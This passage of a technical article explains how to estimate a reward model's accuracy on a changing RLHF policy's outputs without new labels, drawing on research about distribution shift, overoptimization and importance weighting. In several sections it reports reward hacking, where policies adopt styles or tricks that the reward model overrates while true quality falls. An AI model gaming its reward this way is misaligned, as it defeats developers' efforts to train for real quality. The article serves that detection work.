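# Predicting reward model accuracy on policy outputs without labels

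## What reward accuracy is and why it goes unmeasured during training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, on people's judgments of its answers. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. While the policy trains, the reward model gives its responses to prompts scores that are meant to represent human preference.

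Reward accuracy is roughly how often a reward model ranks two responses the way people would. Developers usually measure it on responses from before the policy's training began. As training changes the policy, the reward model grades new kinds of text on which nobody has checked its accuracy. Researchers who study distribution shift, the difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on, have methods for predicting a classifier's accuracy on new data without new labels. These methods also apply to reward models, with some changes, because a reward model is in effect a classifier of pairs of responses.

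### How a reward model comes to steer a policy

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) breaks RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimizing the policy.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example of the first step. The researchers took a model fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts, sampled summaries from it and from other sources, and sent pairs in large batches to hired labelers, who picked the better summary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a faster variant in which labelers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. Most of those responses came from models trained only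 on human demonstrations, before any reinforcement learning. The starting policy is the model whose outputs supply the labeled comparisons.

The second step turns the choices into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. For a prompt x and two responses A and B, with r the reward model's score:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

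The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, called the reward gap, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. A gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that people prefer the first response, a gap of 1 to 73%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this formula is still the common choice for reward models that output a single number.

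Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state the formula's assumptions about labelers. Each response has a fixed true value, each labeler perceives that value with some bias, and the difference between a labeler's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, labelers often pick the worse response when the two values are close, but seldom when they are far apart.

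In the third step, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score: β × log(probability of the response under the current policy / its probability under the starting policy). The average of that logarithm over the current policy's responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting policy's. It is measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm) and is zero when the two policies are identical. Sampling 1,000 responses from the starting policy and keeping only the best-scored one gives a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and the reinforcement learning policies of Stiennon and colleagues ended training with divergences between about 2 and 19 nats. They wrote that the penalty keeps the policy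 exploring and stops it from drifting too far from the outputs that the reward model saw in training.

### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy, for a given distribution of pairs, as the probability that sign(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) equals the sign of the true difference in quality, where the sign is 1, 0 or −1. Under this definition, a tied score is correct only if the responses are truly equal. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead drops the pairs that people called a tie. *Ties Matter* (2023), which covers automatic metrics of text quality, treats a tie as a third class that a metric can predict correctly or incorrectly. Another common rule gives a tied score half credit, the expected result of a coin flip.

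Reward accuracy can be defined as the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the truly preferred response higher, excluding human ties and counting tied scores as half right. The truly preferred response is the one most of the labeler population would choose if all of them were asked. Leaving out near-ties raises the reported accuracy because they are the hardest pairs.

A reward model's quality depends on more than its accuracy. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can learn very slowly from even a perfectly accurate reward model if the scores barely separate the policy's typical responses. Accuracy also depends on which response pairs are used to measure it. In the results that Song and colleagues compile, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 93.8% on the curated benchmark RewardBench but 56.6% on a set of real users' preferences.

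The reward gap also gives the reward model's confidence on each pair, which is the implied probability that its choice is correct. This equals σ of the absolute gap, so it is never below 50%. A reward model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 80%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by a team at Anthropic, plots accuracy against the score difference and compares it with the logistic curve. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The team claimed this calibration only for data similar to the training set.

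### Why held-out accuracy describes the starting policy

Developers measure accuracy by setting aside some of the labeled comparisons before training the reward model, then testing it on them. This keeps them from mistaking memorization for accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the reward model stays accurate as the policy changes, because the held-out pairs come from the same pool as the training pairs. InstructGPT's comparison data covered 33,000 prompts, while its reinforcement learning used a separate set of 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

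Training uses on-policy pairs, meaning two responses to the same prompt, both sampled from the current policy. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely, so the ranking within the group determines how the policy changes. Held-out sets can differ from on-policy pairs even before training starts. About half of the 10,790 comparisons used for Stiennon and colleagues' first reward model paired a model's summary with one written by a Reddit user.

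*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses separate notation for two changes that can occur between the labeled data and the current policy's outputs. The prompts can come from a different source, and the policy can answer the same prompts differently. If people's preference between any two given responses stays the same, the change is a covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but their correct labels do not. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows why more comparisons from the starting policy may not help. Even with unlimited comparisons, a reward model that cannot represent human preference exactly will converge to the best approximation for the starting policy's outputs, which is generally not the best one for a later policy's outputs.

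The obvious remedy is to label pairs from each new checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved partway through training. The Anthropic team regarded human comparison of these snapshots as the rigorous test but noted that it "can be slow and expensive". They collected new comparisons from updated policies roughly weekly for about five weeks, but a training run passes through many policies between rounds. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues counted it as an advantage of reward models that people need not judge every interaction, which is usually impractical. Without those judgments, however, there are no labels for measuring the reward model's accuracy. Engineers can track substitutes. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends score distributions, disagreement among verifiers and responses with unusually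 high rewards, though none of these measures accuracy.

An answer key makes it possible to measure reward accuracy during training, but some tasks, such as writing a tactful condolence letter, have none. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked all 25,600 responses in each training run against known answers and found that the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps.

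Researchers who need ground-truth preference labels therefore often simulate them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called a gold reward model. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on these after holding out a tenth for testing. A gold model can label any checkpoint's outputs at almost no cost, so researchers can compute true accuracy throughout a run. But human preferences are probably harder to predict, because the gold model's labels in this setup were always consistent and it shared its architecture with the models trained on them.

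### The estimation problem

A label-free estimator is a procedure that predicts accuracy on new data from old labeled data and new unlabeled data. For a reward model, its inputs are:

- the reward model r, which stays fixed and can score any response;
- labeled pairs (x, A, B, h) with responses from the starting policy, where h records which response the labeler preferred;
- unlabeled pairs (x, A, B) with both responses from the current policy.

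The method estimates the probability that r ranks a fresh on-policy pair correctly. It may fit additional models to the old labels, but it gets no new human judgments.

A single overall figure is often not enough. An accuracy of 72% could be 80% on half of the prompts and 64% on the other half, and the policy will improve faster on the first half. One of the reward models that Frick and colleagues tested picked the correct of two answers 79% of the time on competition mathematics and 59% on graduate-level science questions. So the estimator should also give a figure for each kind of prompt, such as coding or medical advice, and for each kind of response, such as refusals or very long answers. Accuracy is hard to measure precisely in small groups. With 50 labeled pairs, the standard error of a measured accuracy near 72% is more than 6 percentage points.

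### Two differences from image classification

Much of the work on predicting accuracy without labels used image classifiers, but pairs of responses differ from images in two ways that matter for these predictions.

Symmetry makes a reward model's accuracy harder to estimate without labels. If A is better than B, swapping the two changes the correct label from "first" to "second". It also changes the sign of the reward gap, a property that Sun and colleagues call anti-symmetry, so the reward model's preference flips too. When the order is randomized, each label is correct half the time, whatever the policy writes, and the reward model prefers the first response in about half the pairs at every checkpoint, however accurate it is. With an image classifier, a change in how often it predicts each class can be a clue. If a program that used to flag pneumonia in 10% of patients' chest X-rays now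 flags 40%, either the patients have changed or the program is failing, and some estimators use this kind of clue. Symmetry also has a benefit, because chance accuracy is always 50% and class imbalance can't inflate the result.

The other difference is that preference labels are noisier. Most people agree on whether a photograph shows a cat, but InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Within a second group, who had supplied no training data, the rate was 77.3%. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Agreement also varies with the kind of prompt. In *RMB* (2024), a reward model benchmark, annotators agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. *HREF* (2024), which allowed "tie" as an answer, found human agreement between 59.5% and 74.3% across 11 categories of task.

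Noise of this sort puts a ceiling on measured accuracy. A simple way to model it, which *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) uses, is to suppose that some labels have the chosen and rejected responses swapped. If a reward model finds the truly preferred response with probability a, and each label is independently wrong with probability e, then:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Even a perfect reward model, with a = 1, then has a measured accuracy of only 1 − e. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². An agreement rate of 72.6% gives e ≈ 16%, which caps measured accuracy at about 84%. InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4% of labels, which under these assumptions would mean they picked the truly preferred response about 83% of the time.

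That figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors fall evenly. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes instead that labelers who must choose between equally good responses pick at random. Suppose labelers always agree on 45% of pairs and flip a coin on the other 55%. They again agree about 72.6% of the time, but now the ceiling is also 72.6%, and a reward model that matches 72.4% of labels is almost perfect on the pairs that have a right answer. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which assumption is closer to the truth.

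The ceiling can also change during training. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on pairs from a supervised model, but only about 65% of the time on pairs of varied samples from a single reinforcement learning policy, the hardest comparisons reported. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already noted that similar outputs from one policy have no unambiguous ground truth. Measured accuracy could therefore fall between two checkpoints even if the reward model had become no worse at finding the better response.

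### A running example

Suppose a team has 1,000 labeled pairs of responses from its starting policy, none of which were used to fit the reward model. The reward model ranks 720 of them correctly, so its accuracy is 72%, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Partway through policy training, the team saves a checkpoint, samples two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and scores them all with the reward model, but nobody labels these new pairs. Assume that every label in this example is correct.

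The reward model's accuracy on the new pairs might be 78%, perhaps because the policy now either solves a problem or plainly fails at it, which makes the two responses in a pair easier to tell apart. It might equally be 58%, perhaps because the policy has picked up a confident, padded style that the reward model overrates, and the responses in most pairs now differ mainly in how much of that style they contain. Sampling error can't explain a 20-point difference. The team can reasonably continue training if accuracy is 78%, but at 58% the reward model is wrong on 420 of the 1,000 pairs, and the team should stop and buy new labels. To decide, the team has only the 1,000 old pairs with their labels, the 1,000 new pairs without labels, and the reward model's scores for both.

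## How reward accuracy falls as the policy changes

The best-known experiments on reward models under a changing policy used a gold reward model to track the quality of the policy's responses. That quality is related to, but different from, the accuracy of the reward model being studied.

### Gold reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from their gold model, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of them in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the trained reward model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's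 gold score to zero. Two formulas then fit the gold score R:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gain in gold reward, and β determines how quickly that gain erodes. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It returns to its starting value at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

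The reinforcement learning formula also fits results from direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward, and the formula fit them with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Early work by Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference comparisons but found no explicit law for it, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

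An idealized training step multiplies each response's probability by exp(ε × its reward), with ε small, and then rescales. This changes the average gold score by ε times the covariance of reward and gold score among the policy's responses. That covariance is half the average, over on-policy pairs, of the reward gap times the gold score gap. The product is negative when the reward model misranks a pair, so if the gold score is falling, the reward model misranks on-policy pairs on average when each pair is weighted by the size of its product. Plain accuracy weights every pair equally and can stay high while the gold score falls. For example, if nine pairs in ten are ranked correctly with a product of 0.1 each and the tenth is misranked with a product of −1, accuracy is 90%, but the average product is −0.01 and the policy is getting worse.

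A fixed reward model seems to hold the policy back. In a summarization experiment in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, stopped improving after about 100,000 samples. Runs that retrained the reward model at that point then improved significantly.

### Accuracy under shifted prompts and shifted responses

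LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early direct measurement of accuracy under distribution shift in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested a public reward model on English summarization comparisons similar to its training data, and on versions with the prompts, the responses or both translated into French, Spanish and German. They also measured expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting the pairs into ten bins by confidence, taking the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging these differences weighted by the number of pairs in each bin.

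| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for translating the prompts. This is a problem for RLHF because policy training mostly changes the responses.

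To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced random words. Light damage to the responses lowered accuracy faster than confidence, which left the reward model overconfident. Under heavy damage confidence collapsed too, and calibration ended up better than on clean text. They warn that heavy damage may change which response is really better, so the light end of the range is more informative. The translations behaved like damage to about 15% of the words, which is in the overconfident range. (The same paper adapts an outlier detector to flag such inputs.)

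Some shifts don't reduce accuracy. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trained reward models on English answers from Reddit and tested them on translations. On legal advice in Korean, an English-trained model reached 60%, against 69% for a model trained on Korean. On simple explanations in Chinese, the English-trained and Chinese-trained models both reached 68%. A team can't use either set of experiments to predict how many points of accuracy it will lose in its own run, because reinforcement learning doesn't translate a policy's answers or scramble their words.

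### Measurements on the policy's own responses

Part of the accuracy loss exists before policy training starts. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of data, with a public reward model as the gold standard. One trained entirely on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 58.7% of pairs sampled from the 2.8-billion-parameter starting policy. Another, trained entirely on pairs from that policy, ranked 66.0% of them correctly. Matching the training data to the policy recovered about 7 points of the 17.5-point drop. The rest probably reflects how hard it is to rank two responses from the same model.

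Results from Frick and colleagues support the same conclusion. They paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same language model, and the best of the reward models and judges they tested averaged 69% accuracy across five benchmarks. On programming problems, two of the dedicated reward models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) contains one of the most detailed records of what happens later in a run. The researchers trained policies on creative writing for about 460 steps. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and pick the better one. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, serves as the gold model and gives each checkpoint an Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, as in chess.

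On a fixed set of human-written stories, a 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold model 83.2% of the time when trained to reason before its verdict, and 60.0% without that training. The policy trained against the 83% judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained against the 60% judge was rated 542. Accuracy on the fixed set also didn't predict which type of judge would produce policies with higher peaks. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate than judges that answered at once, but policies trained against the judges that answered at once peaked higher in seven of eight matched settings. The two types were trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

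These ratings are strong evidence that the reward stopped tracking the gold standard, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because Raychev and colleagues didn't measure how often the judge and the gold model agreed on individual pairs from the changing policy. The gold model is also fallible. It matched 79% of held-out Reddit votes on human-written stories, and nobody checked it against human judgments of the policy's later stories.

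In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on writing and roleplay, with a language model scoring responses against a rubric. Under a fixed scorer, later responses received a narrower range of scores, which made responses to the same prompt harder to tell apart. Known tricks for gaming the score also became more common, rising from 7.7% of writing responses before training to 13.8% and 14.7% after training with two fixed-rubric methods. Writing quality still rose slightly in both cases, while roleplay quality fell by about a point.

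A poor rubric at the start might explain this, but Li and colleagues ran a control. Their method revises the scoring system every five steps, and in an audit of 480 groups of responses, its rewards agreed better with blind preference rankings at most checkpoints. For the control, they used the final scoring system unchanged from the first step, and roleplay quality reached only 60.6, compared with 65.7 with revision. So even a scoring system that suited the end of one run did poorly when it stayed fixed throughout another.

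### A run in which the reward stayed reliable

Reward accuracy doesn't always fall as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a judge built on a 27-billion-parameter model estimates the probability that a math answer is correct, and a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trains on that probability. The average reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout training. The judge's calibration error over all 25,600 answers was 0.074, and a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 95.6% of the time.

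The 95.6% figure overstates how well the judge ranks on-policy pairs. Most of these pairs compare answers to different problems, so the judge gets credit for telling easy problems from hard ones. A more relevant test uses groups of eight answers to the same problem, only one of which is correct. The judge gave the correct answer the top score in 59.3% of those groups, which is well above the 12.5% expected by chance but far below 95.6%.

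Several features of the experiment may explain why the reward held up. A math answer's correctness doesn't depend on how persuasive it sounds, so a policy has less to exploit than in creative writing. The run lasted only 100 steps and included a KL penalty, and the policy's score on a held-out math test rose only from 72.2% to 76.8%, so its answers may not have changed much. In 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so those groups gave the policy almost no usable signal. The judge was also about 15 times the size of the policy. With one random seed and one subject, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

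In a second experiment from the same paper, a change of prompts was enough to make the judge overconfident. The policy trained only on problems it had mostly failed at the start, but the judge had been calibrated on problems of mixed difficulty. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, when the policy's true accuracy was 0.17. It still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, at 89%.

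### Near-tie errors

Accuracy can fall even though the reward model hasn't changed. In a simple model of how this happens, the score of a response is r = q + e, where q is its true quality and e is the reward model's error. Across the policy's responses to a prompt, q and e are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1.

For two responses, the reward gap is the quality gap plus the difference in errors. Each of these has variance 2, so on average half of any observed reward gap is real. Given a gap of g in favor of one response, the quality gap is normal with mean g/2 and variance 1. The probability that the higher-scored response is truly better is therefore

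P(correct | g) = Φ(g/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A gap of 2 is right 84% of the time, and a gap of 0.5 only 60%. If the policy's responses bunch together, more pairs have small gaps and average accuracy falls. These are near-tie errors.

Averaging over all pairs gives an overall accuracy. With standard deviations s for quality and t for error, it is

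accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(s/t)/π

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, write the same accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically. When quality and the reward model's errors have equal spreads, accuracy is 75%. If the spread in quality halves while the errors stay the same, accuracy falls to 65%, and if it halves again, accuracy falls to 58%.

In the running example, the starting accuracy of 72% corresponds to a quality spread 0.83 times the error spread. Accuracy would drop to 58% if the quality spread shrank to about 31% of its original size, and would rise to 78% if it grew by about 46%.

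An engineer watching the scores would see only part of this drop, because the reward model's errors keep the scores apart even when the responses are almost equally good. In the running example, halving the quality spread from 1 to 0.5 would shrink typical reward gaps by only about a fifth. Gaps of the same size would also become less reliable. When two scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring response would be the better one 74% of the time instead of 84%.

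### How training selects errors

Training favors responses with high scores, and high scores are partly due to error. Under the same assumptions, with quality q and error e each having variance 1, suppose the new policy always returns the highest-scoring of 1,000 draws from the starting policy. Its responses score about 4.6 on average, half from quality and half from error. Gao and colleagues show that, in general, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score times Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)). The scores of two such responses are also close together, because the maximum of 1,000 draws varies little. The reward model would rank a pair of them correctly only about 61% of the time, down from 75% for pairs from the starting policy.

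Scores can become inflated without the ranking getting worse. If q and e are still normal and independent, the policy that best balances score against KL penalty has higher average quality and higher average error than before, but the spread of each is unchanged, so accuracy remains 75%. The reward model now overrates nearly every response, but by similar amounts for the two responses in a pair.

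This model can't explain the whole decline in gold reward. Gao and colleagues note that if errors were normal and independent of quality, a higher score would always mean higher expected quality, so the gold curve would never turn down. Another plausible cause is a type of response that was rare or absent in the reward model's training data and that it scores far too high.

### Confident errors

Suppose the confident, padded style from the running example adds 3 to the score and nothing to quality. If one response in each pair has the style, the reward gap favors that response by 3 on average. The reward model then ranks 56% of these pairs correctly, while the old formula Φ(g/2) predicts 88%. Near ties can be recognized by their small gaps, but these errors have large gaps, so they look like confident rankings.

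A held-out test can easily miss such a style. If it occurs in 1 of every 1,000 responses from the starting policy, the running example's labeled set of 2,000 responses would contain about two cases. But with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.5, the policy that best balances score against the penalty multiplies the odds of the style by e⁶, or about 400, so the style would appear in 29% of responses.

Reaching that point takes time, and many runs stop before then. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy, scoring errors on sufficiently improbable responses have a negligible effect up to any fixed training time. How improbable the responses must be increases exponentially with the length of the run. This is consistent with the good behavior of the 100-step math run, but it's also a reason not to extrapolate from that run to one many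 times longer.

Pair accuracy can also miss such a habit once it has spread to every response. Accuracy is lowest while the habit is spreading, because many pairs then contain one padded response and one unpadded response. Once every response is padded, the bonuses cancel and accuracy returns to 75%. People may dislike the padded style, but on-policy pairs no longer include an unpadded response to compare it with.

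### Whether accuracy is the right target

Reward accuracy only loosely predicts the quality of the trained policy, which is what developers care about. Wen and colleagues made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. For each pairing, they optimized a policy against the non-gold model and measured its improvement as a share of what optimizing the gold model directly would achieve. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies.

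Using on-policy pairs did not clearly help. When Wen and colleagues tested accuracy on responses from the model they were about to train, instead of a benchmark's mixture, the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose slightly to 0.65 for PPO. These responses came from the starting policy, so the result doesn't show whether accuracy on responses from later checkpoints would predict better. Frick and colleagues found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with lower human ratings of the policies trained with those models.

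Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the reward model's scores are. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, which is the variance of these scores across the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared reward gap over on-policy pairs. They prove a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so an eightfold cut in variance doubles it.

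Their experiments included a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave responses similar scores. It improved the policy more slowly than several models with on-policy accuracy between 59% and 66%. After one pass through the data, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy, and 0.94 with a measure combining the two. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general. Accuracy mattered more as training went on. The gold reward leveled off sooner with less accurate models, and models that did well on UltraFeedback but poorly on the policy's own responses tended to cause reward hacking, where the reward model's score rises at the expense of true quality.

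The two kinds of error therefore affect the policy differently. In an algorithm that uses raw scores, a near-tie error barely moves the policy because the reward gap is small, while a confident error moves it a long way in the wrong direction. Some algorithms don't limit the effect of near-tie errors in this way. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group, so a group of near ties can push the policy as hard as a group with clear differences. The online method that Raychev and colleagues used takes only the judge's verdict on each pair, not its confidence.

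Some reward errors help the policy improve. Shang and colleagues show that a policy can get stuck on mediocre responses it already produces often, and that scoring those responses too low can push it toward better ones. They designed versions of accuracy that weight each wrong ranking by its likely harm. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

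Even if the team in the running example knew that accuracy had fallen to 58%, it couldn't tell from that figure alone how much damage to expect. The team is mainly wasting computation if most of the 420 wrong rankings are near ties, but if many of them have large gaps, the policy is learning to write worse answers.

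## What unlabeled data can determine, and how old labels can be reweighted

The team in the running example has to find out that accuracy is 58% before it can ask how much harm that does. Unlabeled pairs alone can't determine the accuracy, however many there are. The team must also assume something about how people's preferences on the new pairs relate to their preferences on the old ones. One common assumption leads to a simple estimator that reuses the old labels, but the estimator works only while the policy has changed little.

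### Two worlds with identical data

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general limit on estimating accuracy without labels. Suppose a researcher knows everything about the old distribution, including its labels, and everything about the new inputs except their labels. Without further assumptions about the shift or the classifier, this knowledge determines the classifier's accuracy on the new data only if it also determines the probability of each label for every new input. Anyone who had those probabilities could build the best possible classifier for the new data, so estimating an arbitrary classifier's accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier.

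The proof takes two sets of label probabilities that both fit the data and builds a classifier from them. Wherever the two sets disagree, the classifier picks a label that is less likely under the first set than under the second. Its accuracy is therefore lower under the first set, and we cannot tell from the data which set is correct.

A small version of the proof fits the running example. Of the 1,000 new pairs, suppose 200 compare a response in the confident, padded style with a plain one, and the reward model prefers the padded response every time. None of the 1,000 old pairs contains the style. On the other 800 new pairs the reward model is right 580 times. Two worlds fit these facts:

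- In world A, people like the style and would choose the padded response in all 200 pairs. The reward model is right on 780 pairs, or 78%.
- In world B, people dislike the style and would choose the plain response in all 200 pairs. The reward model is right on 580 pairs, or 58%.

The old pairs, the old labels, the new pairs and all the scores are the same in both worlds, so any label-free estimator returns the same number in both and is wrong by at least 10 points in one of them. A guess of 68% is off by exactly 10 points in each world, which is the smallest worst-case error possible. A million more unlabeled pairs would let us estimate very precisely the share of pairs that contrast the two styles, which is 20%, but not which style people prefer.

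The theorem covers arbitrary classifiers, but the team has one particular reward model, whose accuracy can be the same in both worlds. If it had preferred the padded response in 100 of the 200 pairs and the plain one in the other 100, its accuracy would be 68% in either world. Policy training makes such an even split less likely, because it favors whatever the reward model consistently scores highly.

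So no estimator works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with covariate shift and label shift. Under label shift, the mix of labels changes but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. The same data can imply one accuracy under covariate shift and another under label shift. For preference pairs, label shift is easy to rule out. Random ordering fixes the mix of labels at half and half, so label shift would leave the distribution of pairs unchanged, but the new responses are visibly different from the old ones.

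### Whether covariate shift is plausible for preferences

Correcting for covariate shift helps only if preferences stay fixed and the old data covers the kinds of pairs the new policy produces. Worlds A and B both meet the first condition, since preferences about padding don't change within either world. They differ only on pairs the old data doesn't cover.

Assuming fixed preferences is reasonable over a training run of days or weeks, because updating the policy doesn't change which of two existing summaries people prefer. The labels can still change for other reasons, such as new labelers or instructions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a systematic shift in labelers' state during judging could change the reward model's fitted score differences, and through them the odds of one response over another. The text doesn't record a labeler's state, so the same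 pair can have different label probabilities when people judge it under different conditions.

Coverage is the weaker condition. As *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, a language model gives every possible response a probability above zero, so formally the starting policy could have produced anything the new policy writes. But a style that is common under the new policy may have been too rare under the starting policy to appear in a labeled set of realistic size.

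The team could estimate labels for new responses from those of the most similar old ones, but this requires trusting a measure of similarity. The reward model already extends old labels to new responses. If it is wrong about a type of response because no labeled example is similar, another model trained on the same labels may well be wrong about it too.

### Weighting old pairs to resemble new ones

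Where coverage is adequate, we can still use the old labels by weighting each old pair in proportion to how much more common pairs like it have become.

Suppose this time that 50 of the 1,000 old pairs compare a padded response with a plain one. The reward model ranked 17 of these correctly (34%), along with 703 of the other 950 (74%), for the same total of 720. In the new sample, 400 of the 1,000 pairs make this comparison. Their share rose from 5% to 40%, so each of the 50 old pairs gets a weight of 8. The share of all other pairs fell from 95% to 60%, so each of those gets a weight of about 0.63. The weighted accuracy is 0.4 × 34% + 0.6 × 74% = 58%, which gives the team a reason to stop training without any new labels.

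Importance weighting applies the same idea to individual pairs instead of kinds of pairs. For a prompt x and responses A and B, the weight is the product of two probability ratios:

w = [π_new(A | x) / π_old(A | x)] × [π_new(B | x) / π_old(B | x)]

Here π_old is the starting policy and π_new is the current one. With c equal to 1 if the reward model agrees with the label on a pair and 0 if it doesn't, the estimate is

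estimated accuracy = Σ w c / Σ w

where both sums run over the old labeled pairs. The formula follows from writing out the probability of drawing a labeled pair, which is the probability of the prompt, times the probabilities of the two responses, times the probability of the label. Under covariate shift the label's probability is the same before and after, so it cancels from the ratio. So does the prompt's, if the prompts come from the same source. Otherwise the weight needs a third ratio, for the prompt.

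For example, suppose that as the policy trains, response A's log-probability rises from −80 to −77 and response B's falls from −90 to −91. The probability ratios are e³ and e⁻¹, so the pair's weight is their product, e², or about 7.4.

Old labels are easier to reweight for reward models than for image classifiers. Nobody knows the probability that a camera will produce a given photograph, so researchers who reweight images have to estimate the ratios from data. A language model gives the probability of any response, so researchers can compute the ratios directly, without samples from the new policy. However, the labeled responses must come from a policy with known probabilities. Many comparison sets don't meet this requirement, including Stiennon and colleagues' pairs that contain summaries by Reddit users.

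### How fast the usable sample shrinks

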